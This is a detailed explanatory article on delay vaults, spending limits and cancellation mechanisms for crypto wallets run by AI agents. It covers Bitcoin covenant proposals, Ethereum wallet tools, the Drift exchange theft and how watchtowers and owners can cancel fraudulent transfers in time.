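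The network fee for a trigger or a recovery can't come from the vaulted money, so the owner needs some bitcoin elsewhere to pay it. *Bitcoin Vault Covenants* reports that a trigger and a withdrawal together take up 413 virtual bytes, the unit used to price space in a Bitcoin block. At 10 satoshis per virtual byte (a satoshi is a hundred-millionth of a bitcoin), the fee for both is 4,130 satoshis. That is less than 0.01% of a 0.5 BTC withdrawal but 41% of a 10,000-satoshi payment, so an agent would have to make small payments from its float.

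### When the thief has the recovery key too

A BIP 345 vault fails if a thief gets the keys to the recovery address, because the thief can send everything there and then spend it. Möser and colleagues had already criticised a similar scheme from a 2013 forum post for this weakness, arguing that it only secured the money with one more key, as a multisig does. This somewhat understates the value of the extra key, because an owner who needs it only in emergencies can lock it away, while the keys of a multisig have to sign every payment.

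Their own vault is recursive, so its covenant applies again after each recovery. The recovery key can only move the money into a new halfway coin, which has the same two exits and a new wait of 100 blocks. Bartoletti, Lande and Zunino (2020), in *Bitcoin covenants unchained*, write a similar vault as a program with two states, 0 for coins in the vault and 1 for coins on their way out. The everyday key can change the state from 0 to 1, and the recovery key can only change it back to 0.

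Suppose a thief has copies of both keys and starts a withdrawal of 10 BTC. The owner uses the recovery key to put the coins back in the vault. The thief starts another withdrawal, and the owner puts the coins back again. Bartoletti and colleagues conclude that stealing the keys becomes "ineffective" because the owner "can keep re-vaulting".

This goes a little too far, because a thief with the stolen recovery key can also put the coins back whenever the owner starts an honest withdrawal. The result is the same stalemate as in a two-owner Safe with Optimism's Timelock Guard, and it lasts until one side misses a withdrawal or gives up. Möser and colleagues accept that a thief could use this to blackmail the owner for a share of the funds, but they argue that blackmail is more work than theft and that having to contact the victim would give the police a lead.

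A longer delay reduces how often the owner must respond to a persistent thief. With a delay of 100 blocks, the thief could force about 525 responses a year, and the owner would lose everything by missing one. A delay of 1,000 blocks, or about a week, would lower that number to about 53, but every honest withdrawal would also take a week.

For an agent's wallet, the fixed recovery address in BIP 345 seems the better choice. The agent never needs the recovery keys, so a person can keep them away from it, and one transaction ends the dispute in the owner's favour. The recursive vault is for an owner who fears losing every key at once, but even then it only stops the thief from getting the money and doesn't return it to the owner.

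### Has Bitcoin adopted any of this?

As of December 2026, the Bitcoin network enforces none of these covenants. Adding instructions like these requires a soft fork, which tightens the network's rules but leaves older software working, and Bitcoin's users and miners rarely agree on one.

BIP 345 has the status "Closed". Its authors stopped advocating it in May 2025 in favour of a more general proposal, BIP 443, and BIP 345 never became active on Bitcoin's main network, according to the Bitcoin Wiki's *OP VAULT*.

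*BIP 443* (Ingala, 2025) proposes an instruction that checks the script of a single coin and tracks how a transaction divides the money. To withdraw 0.5 BTC from a vault holding 10 BTC, one check would subtract the 0.5 BTC that goes to the waiting coin, and another would require the remaining 9.5 BTC to go to a coin with the vault's own script. The first check doesn't set the amount, so the trigger key's signature has to cover it to prevent someone else from changing the split. Wang finds this the best of the proposals for partial withdrawals and for choosing the destination at the time of withdrawal. But BIP 443 was still a draft in late August 2026, with parts of the specification unwritten and no activation mechanism chosen, so it can't activate by December.

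BIP 119 proposes an instruction that would let the owner store a hash of a permitted transaction's outputs in a coin's script. The network would reject any spending transaction that doesn't match. The owner wouldn't have to delete a key or store signatures, but would have to keep the details needed to rebuild the transaction. They would still have to fix the amounts in advance, so the agent couldn't later decide to withdraw just 0.5 BTC from a 10 BTC coin.

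Stacked's *The first real soft-fork fight since Taproot* (2026), a company newsletter, traces BIP 119 to a 2019 draft by the developer Jeremy Rubin and says it now has activation code with specific dates for the first time. According to a forum post, *BIP 119 CTV activation client*, miners can signal support from 30 March 2026 to 30 March 2027, and 1,815 of the 2,016 blocks in a period (90%) must do so for the change to activate. Even with full support, it can't take effect before block 1,001,952, expected in May 2027. Spark's *Bitcoin Covenant Activation*, a vendor's page, puts signalling at 0% so far.

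| Design | Amount | Destination | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-signed transactions | Fixed at deposit | Fixed at deposit, or open until the delay ends | Usable now |
| BIP 119 | Fixed at deposit | Fixed at deposit, or open until the delay ends | Not active; May 2027 at the earliest |
| BIP 345 | Chosen at withdrawal | Chosen at withdrawal | Closed |
| BIP 443 | Chosen at withdrawal | Chosen at withdrawal | Draft, with no activation date |

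### Bitcoin wallets for agents

No agent wallet appears to use a Bitcoin vault yet, though two projects from April 2026 come fairly close.

The wallet company Nunchuk released command-line tools that let agents operate Bitcoin wallets. Its *Open-source Bitcoin agents with bounded authority* (2026) says that anything above a policy limit needs the owner's explicit approval. According to Atlas21's *Nunchuk open source tools for Bitcoin agents with limited authority*, the wallet has a user key, an agent key and a co-signer that applies the policy, which can include daily caps and signing delays. The delay therefore comes from a co-signer that withholds its signature for a while, much like a delay on a provider's server.

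*TEE hardened autonomous agent wallet with Simplicity pre execution* (2026) proposes a wallet that uses covenant rules written in a contract language called Simplicity. The agent checks the rules itself inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a computer that even the machine's operator should be unable to read. The paper acknowledges that the Bitcoin network doesn't enforce these rules, so if someone got the key out of the environment, they could sign a payment that breaks all of them and the network would accept it.

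That wallet also has a timelock of 144 blocks in case the sealed environment fails. After about a day, the timelock lets a group of human administrators take over the coins. It doesn't delay withdrawals made with the agent's key, so a thief who had that key wouldn't have to wait.

An owner who wants a real vault behind an agent today would have to use pre-signed transactions. If the vault held 10 BTC in twenty coins of 0.5 BTC each, the owner could give a watcher all the recovery transactions, since those can pay only the recovery address. But if the agent held all twenty withdrawal transactions, a thief who took over the agent could publish them together and collect 10 BTC a day later. If the owner instead hands them over one at a time, the thief can get at most 0.5 BTC from the vault before the next handover, plus whatever is already in the agent's float. A person then has to approve every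 refill.

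## Which actions should wait, and which can go through at once?

An agent that buys data for a few cents at a time can't wait a day for each purchase, so a useful delay vault has to let some actions through at once. The owner sets the rule for which ones, and a thief who controls the agent will try to stay within it. For most agents, the best rule is probably to let small payments through until they reach a fixed total and to make everything else wait, including changes to the rule.

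### What a wallet can check

A wallet can check the amount of each transfer, the total the agent has spent over a period, whether the owner has approved the recipient, which contract the agent is calling, and how much an action differs from the agent's past behaviour. WAIaaS, an open-source program that runs on the owner's machine between the agent and the blockchain, offers most of these checks. Wallet Guy, a blogger who promotes WAIaaS, also lists a cap on transactions per hour and a rule that confines the agent to office hours in *21 Policy Types, 4 Security Tiers*.

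Delaying payments to new addresses works well against theft, because a thief usually needs to send the money to an address they control. This holds up few payments if the agent pays the same ten suppliers every week. An agent that buys from strangers all day would constantly pay new addresses, so its owner would have to rely more on the size of each payment to decide which ones wait.

A trading agent mostly calls exchange contracts, so its owner can allow those and refuse the rest. The wallet must also check the function and recipient in each call, because many exchange contracts let the caller choose who receives the proceeds of a trade. Otherwise, a thief could make the agent sell the wallet's tokens on an approved exchange and send the proceeds to the thief's address. WAIaaS has a rule for functions, and the agent wallet in MetaMask's *Trading modes* has separate allowlists for addresses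 and token recipients.

Past behaviour can reveal a theft that passes the other checks. If an agent has made 3,000 payments and none exceeded $40, a $95 payment to a new address at 3:00 AM looks suspicious even when the limit is $100. But a new agent has no history, and a thief can read an old agent's payments on the blockchain and imitate them. A contract can't easily run a statistical model, so this check usually has to run on a server. It seems safest to let the check only make the wallet stricter. It could move the $95 payment into the queue, but it should never let a $40,000 payment skip the delay for looking normal, because a thief would then only have to fool the model.

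### Why the wallet needs a running total

Suppose an agent's wallet holds 40,000 USDC and its only rule is that transfers above $100 wait for 24 hours. A thief who controls the agent sends 400 transfers of exactly $100, and none of them waits. At one transfer per Ethereum block, or every 12 seconds, the wallet is empty in 80 minutes. With a threshold of $10, the thief needs 4,000 transfers and a little over 13 hours, which a program can easily manage. If the wallet is a smart account that can batch transfers, the thief could empty it even faster.

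A running total prevents this. If the wallet sends at most $500 without delay in any 24 hours, the thief gets five transfers of $100 or fifty of $10, and the next one waits. For a total T over a period P, the most that a thief can take without delay in a time t is

T × (⌊t / P⌋ + 1),

where the brackets mean rounding down. An owner who cuts off the thief after 16 hours, about the time within which AIXBT's team reacted, loses at most $500 this way. An owner who takes three and a half days loses at most $2,000. The size of each transfer makes no difference to either figure. In effect, the running total sets the size of the float.

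The formula assumes that the wallet counts back 24 hours from each payment. If the count returned to zero at midnight, a thief could take $500 at 23:59 and another $500 at 00:01. *Spending limit*, a page in the documentation for another wallet tool, Kova, describes this weakness. Kova avoids it by storing the time and amount of every payment and adding up the amounts from the last 24 hours. Cobo's *Spend limits* describes rolling limits over an hour, a day, a week and 30 days, and a payment must pass every limit the owner sets. An owner could allow $500 a day but only $2,000 every 30 days, which would also slow a thief who stays unnoticed for weeks.

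Simultaneous payments can exceed a spending limit if the wallet checks each one before recording the others. For example, an agent that has spent $400 of its $500 limit could submit two $100 payments at once, and each would look acceptable on its own. Cobo's *What is a pact* explains that Cobo's system reserves each amount against the total before the payment proceeds. The second payment in this example would therefore fail.

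The total also has to cover every wallet and token the agent controls. Ripple applies each limit in its wallet service to one asset in one wallet, so an owner with ten wallets must create ten limits, and a thief who controls the agent can use up all ten. An agent with a daily limit of $500 on each of three tokens can lose $1,500 a day. A single dollar limit avoids this but needs a price for every token, and if a price is too low, the wallet undercounts what the agent spends. Separate limits seem good enough for an agent that holds only one or two stablecoins, but an agent that trades dozens of tokens probably needs the single dollar limit.

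### A policy with four tiers

Wallet Guy, in *4 Security Tiers for AI Agent Transactions*, gives an example policy for WAIaaS that combines limits, a delay and approval.

| Size of payment | What happens |
|---|---|
| Up to $10 | It goes through at once, and the owner gets no message |
| Over $10, up to $100 | It goes through at once, and the owner gets a notice |
| Over $100, up to $1,000 | It waits five minutes, and the owner can cancel it |
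| Over $1,000 | It waits until the owner approves it |

The policy also sets a limit of $500 a day and $5,000 a month. AIXBT's transfer would have fallen into the top tier.

A thief who knew the policy would stay in the bottom tier. Fifty payments of $10 would use up the day's $500 without triggering a notice. The owner's first sign might be the warning that WAIaaS sends when spending approaches the daily limit, which Wallet Guy mentions in *SPENDING_LIMIT Policy*. If the owner also allowed only ten transactions an hour, the fifty payments would take at least four hours, giving the owner some chance of seeing the warning before the last of them. Basing notices on the running total would help more, because the tenth payment of $10 would then trigger the same notice as a single payment of $100.

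The delay tier protects less than it seems to. A payment of $600 falls into it but also exceeds the $500 daily limit, and Wallet Guy doesn't explain whether WAIaaS then refuses the payment or asks for approval. Presumably it asks, because otherwise no payment above $500 could go through and the approval tier would be useless. The five-minute delay would then apply only to payments between $100 and $500, and few owners will reliably notice and cancel one of those in five minutes. The longest delay in any of Wallet Guy's examples is 15 minutes.

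So most of the protection in this policy comes from the daily limit and the approvals, and the owner still has to be available for every large payment. An owner who wanted to rely on delay would make the third tier cover both smaller and larger payments. The agent might spend up to $500 a day immediately, wait 24 hours for anything larger up to $20,000, and need approval only above that. A thief could then queue $20,000, so this version suits an owner who is sure that somebody will check the queue every day.

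WAIaaS enforces these rules in software on the owner's machine, so an intruder who takes over that machine may be able to bypass them. A delay enforced on a provider's server has the same weakness.

### Safe, MetaMask and ERC-8238

Safe's allowance module lets a chosen address, which can belong to a bot, send up to a set amount of a token to any recipient without the owners' signatures. The module enforces this limit on the blockchain. In Safe's *AI agent with a spending limit for a treasury*, the owners switch on the module, add the agent's address, and set an allowance that resets once a day. A transfer above the remaining allowance needs the usual number of owners' signatures, according to Safe's *Set up and use spending limits*.

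A mistake in that guide shows how easily an owner could set the wrong limit. The sample code sets the allowance to 1,000,000 units, which is 1 USDC because the token has six decimal places, but the closing text gives the daily limit as 10 USDC. Before funding the wallet, an owner should try a payment slightly above the intended limit and check that it fails.

The allowance module has no delay of its own, but an owner could combine it with the Delay Modifier, which holds requests in a queue. The agent's key would be registered as a spender on the allowance module and as a module on the Delay Modifier. Payments within the allowance would go through at once, and larger ones would wait 24 hours. This looks like the simplest way to build a vault with a float on Ethereum from existing parts. Its main weakness is that the whole allowance comes back at each reset, so a thief who strikes just before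 a reset can take the allowance twice within minutes.

MetaMask, which makes a popular crypto wallet, also offers one for agents, in which the owner sets a dollar limit for any 24-hour period. A payment that would take the total over the limit needs the owner's approval through the MetaMask app or an emailed link. According to MetaMask's *Outflow policy*, the total includes transfers, deposits and swaps (exchanges of one token for another). MetaMask simulates each transaction to estimate its value and relies on the allowlists if the simulation fails. The limit applies only in Guard Mode, which MetaMask recommends for most users. Beast Mode removes the limit and the allowlists but still requests approval for transactions that look malicious or risky.

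If swaps count toward the limit, a trading agent needs a much higher limit. When the agent swaps $10 of USDC for ether and then swaps the ether for another stablecoin, MetaMask counts $20, although the money never left the wallet. An agent that trades the same $1,000 ten times a day needs a limit of $10,000, which would let a thief empty any wallet that holds $10,000 or less.

*ERC-8238* (2026), a draft standard for Ethereum by a developer who posts as cmayorga, doesn't count a swap as spending if the value stays in the wallet. In a trial on a test network, the wallet swapped ether for USDC on the exchange Uniswap and its spending counter stayed at zero. This suits trading better, because the owner can allow any amount of trading while keeping the limit on payments low. But a thief could make the agent trade with an accomplice at a terrible price, and the counter wouldn't record the loss.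 The owner would need a separate check that each trade's price is close to the market price.

The draft has the most complete set of rules for a delay vault. The owner can spend a small amount immediately in each period, such as 0.5 ether every 24 hours. Any withdrawal beyond that must wait 24 to 72 hours, during which the owner or one of several guardians can cancel it. Two of three guardians can also approve an urgent withdrawal without the wait. The wallet may call only contracts on an allowlist.

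Cmayorga designed it to protect people from robbers who threaten violence. A victim can truthfully say that most of the money is locked, and the robber can check this on the blockchain. The same rules fit an agent fairly well, because a robber who forces an owner to sign and a thief who takes over an agent both end up with a working key. In an agent's wallet, the agent would hold the owner's key and people would be the guardians. As of April 2026, the author had submitted the draft for formal review but listed no outside reviews, so it is too early to trust the design with much money.

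| Design | What counts | Period | Above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe's allowance module | Each token separately | Resets at fixed times | Needs the owners' signatures |
| MetaMask's Guard Mode | Dollar value of transfers, swaps and deposits | Rolling 24 hours | Needs the owner's approval |
| ERC-8238 | Ether and each token separately, without value-preserving swaps | Resets at fixed times | Waits 24 to 72 hours, or needs two of three guardians |

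### Approvals and signatures that move no money

These limits count money as it leaves the wallet, but an agent can also give someone the right to take money later. ERC-20, Ethereum's usual token standard, lets a wallet approve another address to collect up to a given amount. An exchange's contract needs this approval to collect the tokens a customer wants to sell. Many exchanges ask for unlimited approval so they only have to ask once.

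Suppose the wallet with 40,000 USDC has a daily limit of $500, and a thief makes the agent approve the thief's address for an unlimited amount. The approval moves no money, so it doesn't count toward the limit. The thief then collects all 40,000 USDC in their own transaction, which goes to the token's contract and bypasses the wallet's rules. If the wallet had a queue, the approval would have to wait in it, but an alert based only on amounts would miss the approval, as it would a change of owners.

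The wallet should therefore treat an approval as a payment of the full amount it allows. An approval for $50 would use up $50 of the float, and an unlimited one would always wait. WAIaaS comes close. Wallet Guy puts unlimited approvals in the tier that needs the owner's consent, and the program can also restrict who receives approvals. ERC-8238 allows approvals only for addresses on its allowlist. It also lets the agent approve the exact amount and make the trade in a single transaction, so no approval is left over for anyone to misuse.

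Off-chain signatures are harder to control. With Permit2, a contract that many exchanges use, a wallet's owner signs a message that lets someone collect tokens by submitting it to the blockchain later. The wallet sends no transaction when it signs, so there is nothing to queue. MetaMask says its outflow count currently excludes these signatures. An agent with a $500 limit could sign away 40,000 USDC while its total for the day stayed at zero, unless another check, such as MetaMask's threat scanning, caught it.

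A smart account can close this gap because its own code determines which signatures are valid. If the agent's key is on a Delay Modifier's list but isn't an owner of the Safe, the Safe rejects any message the agent signs, since it accepts only its owners' signatures. This is another reason not to make the agent an owner. An ordinary wallet has no such protection, because the agent's key alone makes a signature valid. The only remedy is to keep no more in that wallet than the owner can afford to lose.

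### Changes to the rules must wait too

A $500 limit gives no protection if a thief can first raise it to $50,000. The crypto exchange Backpack has a good defence against this kind of tampering. Customers can set an optional withdrawal delay of up to 60 days, and according to Backpack Learn, a new length takes effect only after the old delay has run.

Suppose the delay is 24 hours and a thief who has the password and the device that confirms logins gets into the account at 02:00 on Tuesday. If the thief queues a withdrawal immediately, it leaves at 02:00 on Wednesday. If they cut the delay to zero, the change also takes effect at 02:00 on Wednesday. If they add their own address to the customer's address book, it becomes exempt from the delay just after 02:00 on Wednesday, because an address must be listed for longer than the delay to qualify. In all three cases, the customer has a full day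 to lock the account.

Anyone who builds a vault should test that **no series of steps can release the money sooner than the delay allows**. The owner also needs an alert for each of those steps. Backpack Learn lists emails for a new delay and for a scheduled withdrawal, but not for a new address book entry. A customer who got no other warning might not learn of a thief's address until the money had gone there.

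The first version of ERC-8238 failed this test. Increases to the spending limit had to wait, but a shorter spending period took effect at once because the author had classed it as a stricter setting. With a limit of 1 ether per 24 hours, a thief could have shortened the period to an hour and spent 24 ether a day. Cmayorga noticed the problem while answering a reviewer's question, and the second version delays shorter periods too. The first limit for a new token still takes effect at once, which the author left as an open question. A thief with the owner's key could therefore set an enormous limit for any token the owner had never configured.

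Changes that make a wallet stricter should take effect immediately. In ERC-8238, the owner can lower a limit or remove a contract from the allowlist without waiting. Backpack appears to make customers wait whether they lengthen or shorten the delay, so a customer who suspects an intruder and raises it from 24 hours to 72 still has only the 24-hour delay for another day. The ERC-8238 approach seems better, although a thief could use it to annoy the owner by cutting every limit to zero.

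Not every wallet needs a separate wait for rule changes. The owners of a Safe wallet can raise an agent's allowance as soon as they have signed, but they could transfer all the money just as quickly, so a wait on the allowance alone would add no protection. Changing a rule with a given key should require at least as long a wait as taking the money directly with that key.

MetaMask's agent wallet is weaker by this measure. Raising the outflow limit takes one approval from the owner, and MetaMask describes no waiting period afterwards. An owner who meant to approve a single $600 payment, but was careless or deceived and approved a $50,000 limit, would have no time to undo it. MetaMask mentions only a confirmation prompt for switching to Beast Mode, which removes the limit.

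### The Drift theft

Drift, a crypto derivatives exchange on the Solana blockchain, lost about $285 million on April 1, 2026, five days after it stopped delaying changes to its own rules. The exchange had the same kinds of protection as an agent's wallet, including limits on large withdrawals.

A five-person council controlled the Drift exchange's settings, and any two members could approve a change. On March 27, Drift moved the council to a new multisig because the council's membership had changed. The new multisig had no timelock, which removed the delay that would have let people detect and stop a malicious change, according to TRM Labs' *North Korean Hackers Attack Drift Protocol In USD 285 Million Heist* (2026). Range's *Inside the Drift Exploit* also reports that the move ended a delay on administrative actions.

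By April 1, the thieves had tricked two council members into approving transactions that looked routine. At about 16:05 UTC, they used those approvals to take control of the exchange. According to c4lvin's *Reflections on the Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), they then made a worthless token count as valuable collateral and, in the same transaction, raised the withdrawal limits on major assets to around 500 trillion. The limits still worked, but they were now too high to stop the thieves, who made 31 withdrawals in about 12 minutes.

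BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) puts the loss at $285.3 million, based on the account the thieves used for withdrawals. Drift later counted $295.4 million. Drift's *Recovery plan for affected users* (2026), published about a month after the theft, traces roughly $293 million in ether to four wallets the thieves controlled. Drift could watch those wallets but could not take the money back.

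A timelock would probably have prevented most of this. Drift warned its users at around 18:10 and paused the exchange at 18:31, almost two and a half hours after the takeover. That was far too late to stop a theft that took 12 minutes, but a 24-hour timelock would still have had more than 21 hours left. C4lvin recommends at least 48 hours for changes of this kind, which would have kept the thieves from changing the settings until April 3.

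As with AIXBT, though, the team reacted after the money was gone. c4lvin notes that no real-time alert went off as the thieves changed one setting after another. Drift has since made timelocks a condition of reopening and plans to pair them with alerts.

A delay on rule changes might not have saved the timelock, because Drift, not the thieves, removed it as part of a planned move, and nobody who had agreed to the move would have had a reason to cancel it. An agent's owner could make the same mistake when replacing a stolen key or moving to a newer contract, because the new wallet starts with whatever delay its creator sets, which may be zero. The owner should check the new wallet's delay, limits and allowlist before moving money into it.

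## Who can cancel a transfer, and can they do it in time?

A program can cancel a suspicious transfer within minutes, but it will also cancel some legitimate ones. A person judges better but may take most of a day to respond, mainly because people sleep and travel. With a 24-hour window, it is probably best to have a program alert several people at once and to let any of them cancel from a device the agent can't access.

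### From the queue to the cancellation

Suppose a thief queues a transfer of 40,000 USDC on Ethereum at 02:00. The table gives rough estimates of how long each step of the response could take when the network is quiet.

| Step | Automatic program | Owner with a phone | Group that needs three signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The transfer appears in the queue | 12 seconds | 12 seconds | 12 seconds |
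| A watcher notices it | Under a minute | Up to 8 hours | Up to 1 hour |
| Someone judges it | Seconds | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |
| The canceller signs | Seconds | 5 minutes | Up to 6 hours |
| The cancellation enters a block | Under a minute | Under a minute | Under a minute |
| Total | About 2 minutes | Up to 8 hours 20 minutes | Up to 7 hours 30 minutes |

Most of the time available to cancel a transfer is spent waiting for the owner to wake up or for the group to collect signatures. On Bitcoin, each step that needs a block takes about ten minutes.

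An owner who wakes up at 10:00 still has almost 16 hours to cancel the transfer. But if the owner boards a 12-hour flight at 02:00 and then needs another 12 hours to reach the safe that holds the cancelling key, they will be too late.

*Emergency procedures*, by Patka, Arone and colleagues, advises teams that share a multisig to halt transactions, alert everyone and work out which keys are affected within 30 minutes of a key compromise. This is a target, not a measured response time, and it does little good if nobody notices the compromise for hours. Drift's team took far longer than 30 minutes to pause its exchange.

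Companies that rely on people to cancel mostly allow much more time. Amber's *What is 24hr Secure Delay?* describes an optional 24-hour wait on payments from a retail bitcoin app. Documentation for Chia, another blockchain, suggests a 48- to 72-hour wait for vault recovery, so that the owner has ample time to cancel. Recoveries are rare, so a long wait is less disruptive than it would be for an agent's payments.

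### How fees can delay a cancellation

The canceller can't fully control when the cancellation gets into a block. Whoever assembles a block usually picks the transactions that pay the highest fees, so a cancellation that pays too little has to wait.

*Evolving Bitcoin Custody* (Swambo, 2022), a doctoral thesis, designs a Bitcoin vault called Ajolote whose cancellation transactions carry a fixed fee of 40 satoshis per byte. That was far above the average fee at the time, but fees sometimes jump by orders of magnitude. A thief could also deliberately raise them by flooding the network with high-fee transactions until the delay ends.

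A Bitcoin block holds about a million virtual bytes, so filling one at just over 40 satoshis per virtual byte costs about 0.4 BTC. A thief would have to spend about 58 BTC to keep the cancellation out of 144 blocks, but only 2.4 BTC to keep it out of six. The thief would pay less on a busy day, when other people's transactions fill part of each block. Swambo proposes a longer delay, which makes the attack more expensive.

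It also helps if the canceller can raise the fee. BIP 345 would require recovery transactions to be replaceable, so the owner could publish a new version with a higher fee. This matters if someone steals the key that authorises recoveries and publishes a recovery with a very low fee to slow the owner down.

Whoever cancels a transfer must have money ready for the transaction fee. *Risk Framework for Bitcoin Custody Operation with the Revault Protocol* (Swambo and Poinsot, 2021) studies a vault system for companies in which servers called watchtowers monitor withdrawals and cancel bad ones. Each watchtower pays fees from its own wallet, and a thief could disable it by making it spend everything in that wallet. Similarly, an ordinary Ethereum account can't send a cancellation if it has no ether to pay the fee. The owner should keep some ether in the account that sends cancellations and cancel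 a test transfer now and then.

### Harding's small-theft objection

Fees can also make cancelling a theft more expensive than accepting it. Harding (2024), in *OP_VAULT comments*, raised this problem with BIP 345, which lets the holder of a trigger key withdraw part of a vault and return the rest.

In Harding's simplest example, a thief with the trigger key starts a withdrawal so small that the recovery fee would exceed it. The owner might sensibly accept that loss but would still need to rescue the rest of the vault. A thief who mines Bitcoin could prepare thousands of small withdrawals in secret and put them all in one block, and the owner's watchtower would not detect them until the block appeared.

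Harding's most serious example uses partial withdrawals to split the whole vault into about 3,000 equal pieces, roughly as many as fit in a block. Rescuing each piece takes about 100 virtual bytes, so at 100 satoshis per virtual byte the total fee is

3,000 × 100 × 100 = 30,000,000 satoshis = 0.3 BTC.

If the vault held 10 BTC, each piece would be worth about 0.0033 BTC and cost 0.0001 BTC to rescue. The rescue would be worthwhile, but the watchtower would need 0.3 BTC ready in a hot wallet. An owner with three watchtowers would need 0.9 BTC, because any one of them might be the only one working. If the vault held only 0.3 BTC, each piece would cost as much to rescue as it was worth. Harding therefore doubts that a vault holding less than that adds any security beyond that of the trigger key. Fees ten times as high would raise the threshold to 3 BTC.

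A developer who posts as ajtowns replied in the *OP_VAULT comments* thread the next day that each extra piece adds only 66 to 91 virtual bytes, which would cut the 0.3 BTC to between 0.2 and 0.27. The developer also pointed out that a miner who fills a block with tiny thefts gives up ordinary fees worth more than the thefts, and called the attack "more in the realm of vandalism than theft". This is a good answer to the secret block of small withdrawals but a weaker one to the split vault, because there the thief could collect every piece that the watchtower couldn't afford to rescue.

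The remedy Harding and ajtowns agreed on is to make the vault wait one block between withdrawals from the same coin. The thief could then start only one small withdrawal before the owner had a chance to rescue the rest. Harding noted that this would make frequent payments harder. It would affect most agents little, since they could still start a withdrawal about every ten minutes and, as ajtowns suggests, put several payments into each one.

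The objection also applies beyond BIP 345. *Withdrawing OP_VAULT (BIP-345)* (O'Beirne, 2025) explains that the more general instruction now in BIP 443 can be used to build the same kinds of vault, so designers of those vaults would probably need the same one-block wait. On Ethereum, the Delay Modifier largely avoids the problem because its owner can void the whole queue in one call. OpenZeppelin's delayed executor cancels each operation separately, so many small transfers would cost more to cancel.

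### How Bitkey warns its users

Bitkey, a bitcoin wallet made by the payments company Block, has one of the best-documented systems for warning people. The wallet has three keys, and any two can move the money. One is on the customer's phone, one on a separate hardware device, and Block holds the third. A customer who loses one key can use their other key, with Block's help, to move the money to a wallet with new keys. A thief who steals one key could try the same.

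Block therefore uses a process called Delay and Notify, in which its server waits seven days before signing. Customers can't shorten the wait or turn it off (Bitkey, 2025). The server sends a notice through every channel the customer has set up (push notification, text message or email) at the start, every two days after that, and at the end. That makes at least five notices, four of them before the wait is over.

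A customer's chances of missing each of the four notices are not independent, because a thief who controls the customer's only email account can delete them all. If the chances were independent and each were one in two, the customer would miss all four only one time in 16.

One warning on Bitkey's help page reads "Your new Bitkey hardware device will be ready to use in [X] day(s)", which a hurried customer might mistake for a delivery notice. If the thief is using the customer's phone, the customer must disable that phone, install the app on a new one and use the hardware device before tapping "Cancel conflicting recovery", according to the help page. Those steps could easily take a day, which is too long for a 24-hour wait, though fine for a seven-day one.

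After a cancellation, Block can't tell which key holder is the real customer, so anyone who wants to restart the recovery must enter a code that Block sends to the customer's email address or phone number. Block also switches off small payments signed with the phone alone.

Bitkey acknowledges some remaining weaknesses. Text messages don't always arrive. If a customer loses a key and access to their email and phone number, and a thief uses that key to contest the recovery, the money may be locked forever. A dishonest employee could also switch off the notices, helping a thief who has one key complete a recovery unnoticed.

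An agent adds another risk, because many agents can read their owner's email. A thief who took over such an agent could delete the warnings and enter any verification code sent there. **The agent must not be able to control or change the channel that carries alerts and cancellations.** Bitkey's *What are critical alerts and how do I update how I'm notified* says that a customer adding a new email address or phone number must enter a verification code, and may also have to approve the change on the hardware device. A separate device like this would be a good safeguard for an agent's owner, as long as the agent can't operate it.

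### How does a watchtower recognise a theft?

The simplest watchtower reports every withdrawal and lets the owner decide whether to cancel it. Swambo and colleagues call this a notification watchtower and note that it needs only enough information to identify the vault's transactions. A responder watchtower also holds signed recovery transactions, so it can send the money to the recovery wallet without needing anyone's approval or a key that could send the money elsewhere.

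A responder needs a way to tell which withdrawals the owner expects. In the design by Swambo and colleagues, the owner sends the responder an authenticated message before each withdrawal, and the responder cancels any withdrawal that wasn't announced. In Revault, the system for companies that Swambo and Poinsot study, the employees who manage the money must share the complete payment with the responders, called watchtowers, before they start a withdrawal. A watchtower cancels the withdrawal if it finds no payment or if the payment breaks its spending rules. A separate set of servers must also sign the payment, so the managers can't announce one payment and make a different one after the delay.

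In Swambo's Ajolote, cancellation depends on rules alone. The owner limits how fast and during which hours money can leave, and the watchtowers cancel any withdrawal that breaks those limits.

Advance notice of a transfer works badly if it comes from the agent, because a thief who controls the agent can also send notice of a fraudulent transfer. The notice should come from a system the agent can't write to, such as the owner's own list of approved invoices. Without such notice, the watchtower has to rely on its rules, and a thief who knows them can take as much as they permit. Swambo and Poinsot suggest an allowlist of addresses to prevent this, though that won't suit an agent that often pays new recipients.

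Watchtowers can also fail. A thief could cut the server's power or internet connection, or surround it with false network peers so that it never receives the latest blocks. Running several watchtowers helps, since only one has to work. If each has a 5% chance of being down and the failures are independent, the chance that all three are down is 0.0125%, or one in 8,000. But any of the three can cancel an honest withdrawal by mistake. If each does so 1% of the time, independently, about 3% of honest withdrawals will be cancelled.

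### Comparing the cancellers

| Canceller | Likely mistake | What a thief who controlled it could do |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's phone | The owner ignores a real warning or believes a false one | Hide alerts, show false balances and cancel honest transfers |
| A second key | Its holder doesn't know which payments to expect | Cancel honest transfers |
| A group | Members take too long to agree, or each expects another to act | Little with one key, if several must sign |
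| A paid monitoring service | Staff don't know the owner's plans | Ignore a theft, cancel honest transfers and reveal what the owner holds |
| An automatic program | It stops unusual honest payments and allows thefts that fit its rules | Cancel everything or nothing |

A phone is quick to use, but the owner may rely on it both to learn about a transfer and to cancel it. Swambo describes a thief who compromises both the phone and the hardware device at the owner's home, then drains the vault gradually, within the watchtowers' rules, while both screens show the old balance. An alert on a different device would expose the theft.

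If the owner cancels transfers from a phone, a robber who is with them can take it. user1 (2026), in *A design bar for coercion-resistant custody, and where duressfeatures land against it*, argues that the important question is whether the attacker can reach the canceller, not how long the delay is. An owner can't prove that they have no way left to cancel, so a robber who must wait has a reason to harm them. A friend in the same house who could cancel would be "a second victim". O'Beirne and Sanders hope that an owner who can prove the money is locked will be safer from robbers. user1 replies that this may discourage an attack but doesn't protect the owner once one has begun. Anyone with enough money to attract robbers should have at least one canceller in another place.

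The person who can cancel a transfer could hold a second key. Quantus' *Weekly update* (2026) describes accounts in which a guardian, such as a spouse, can cancel outgoing payments during the delay but can't sign any. But a guardian may not know which payments an agent should be making, so the alert should state the recipient and purpose as well as the amount. The purpose should not come only from the agent, because a thief could make it up.

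A group is less likely than one person to cancel on a whim, but collecting three signatures at 02:00 is hard. Letting any one member cancel is much faster, but it gives each member the power to block payments. This seems worthwhile for stopping theft, because a wrong cancellation usually delays a payment by another day, while a missed theft can empty the wallet.

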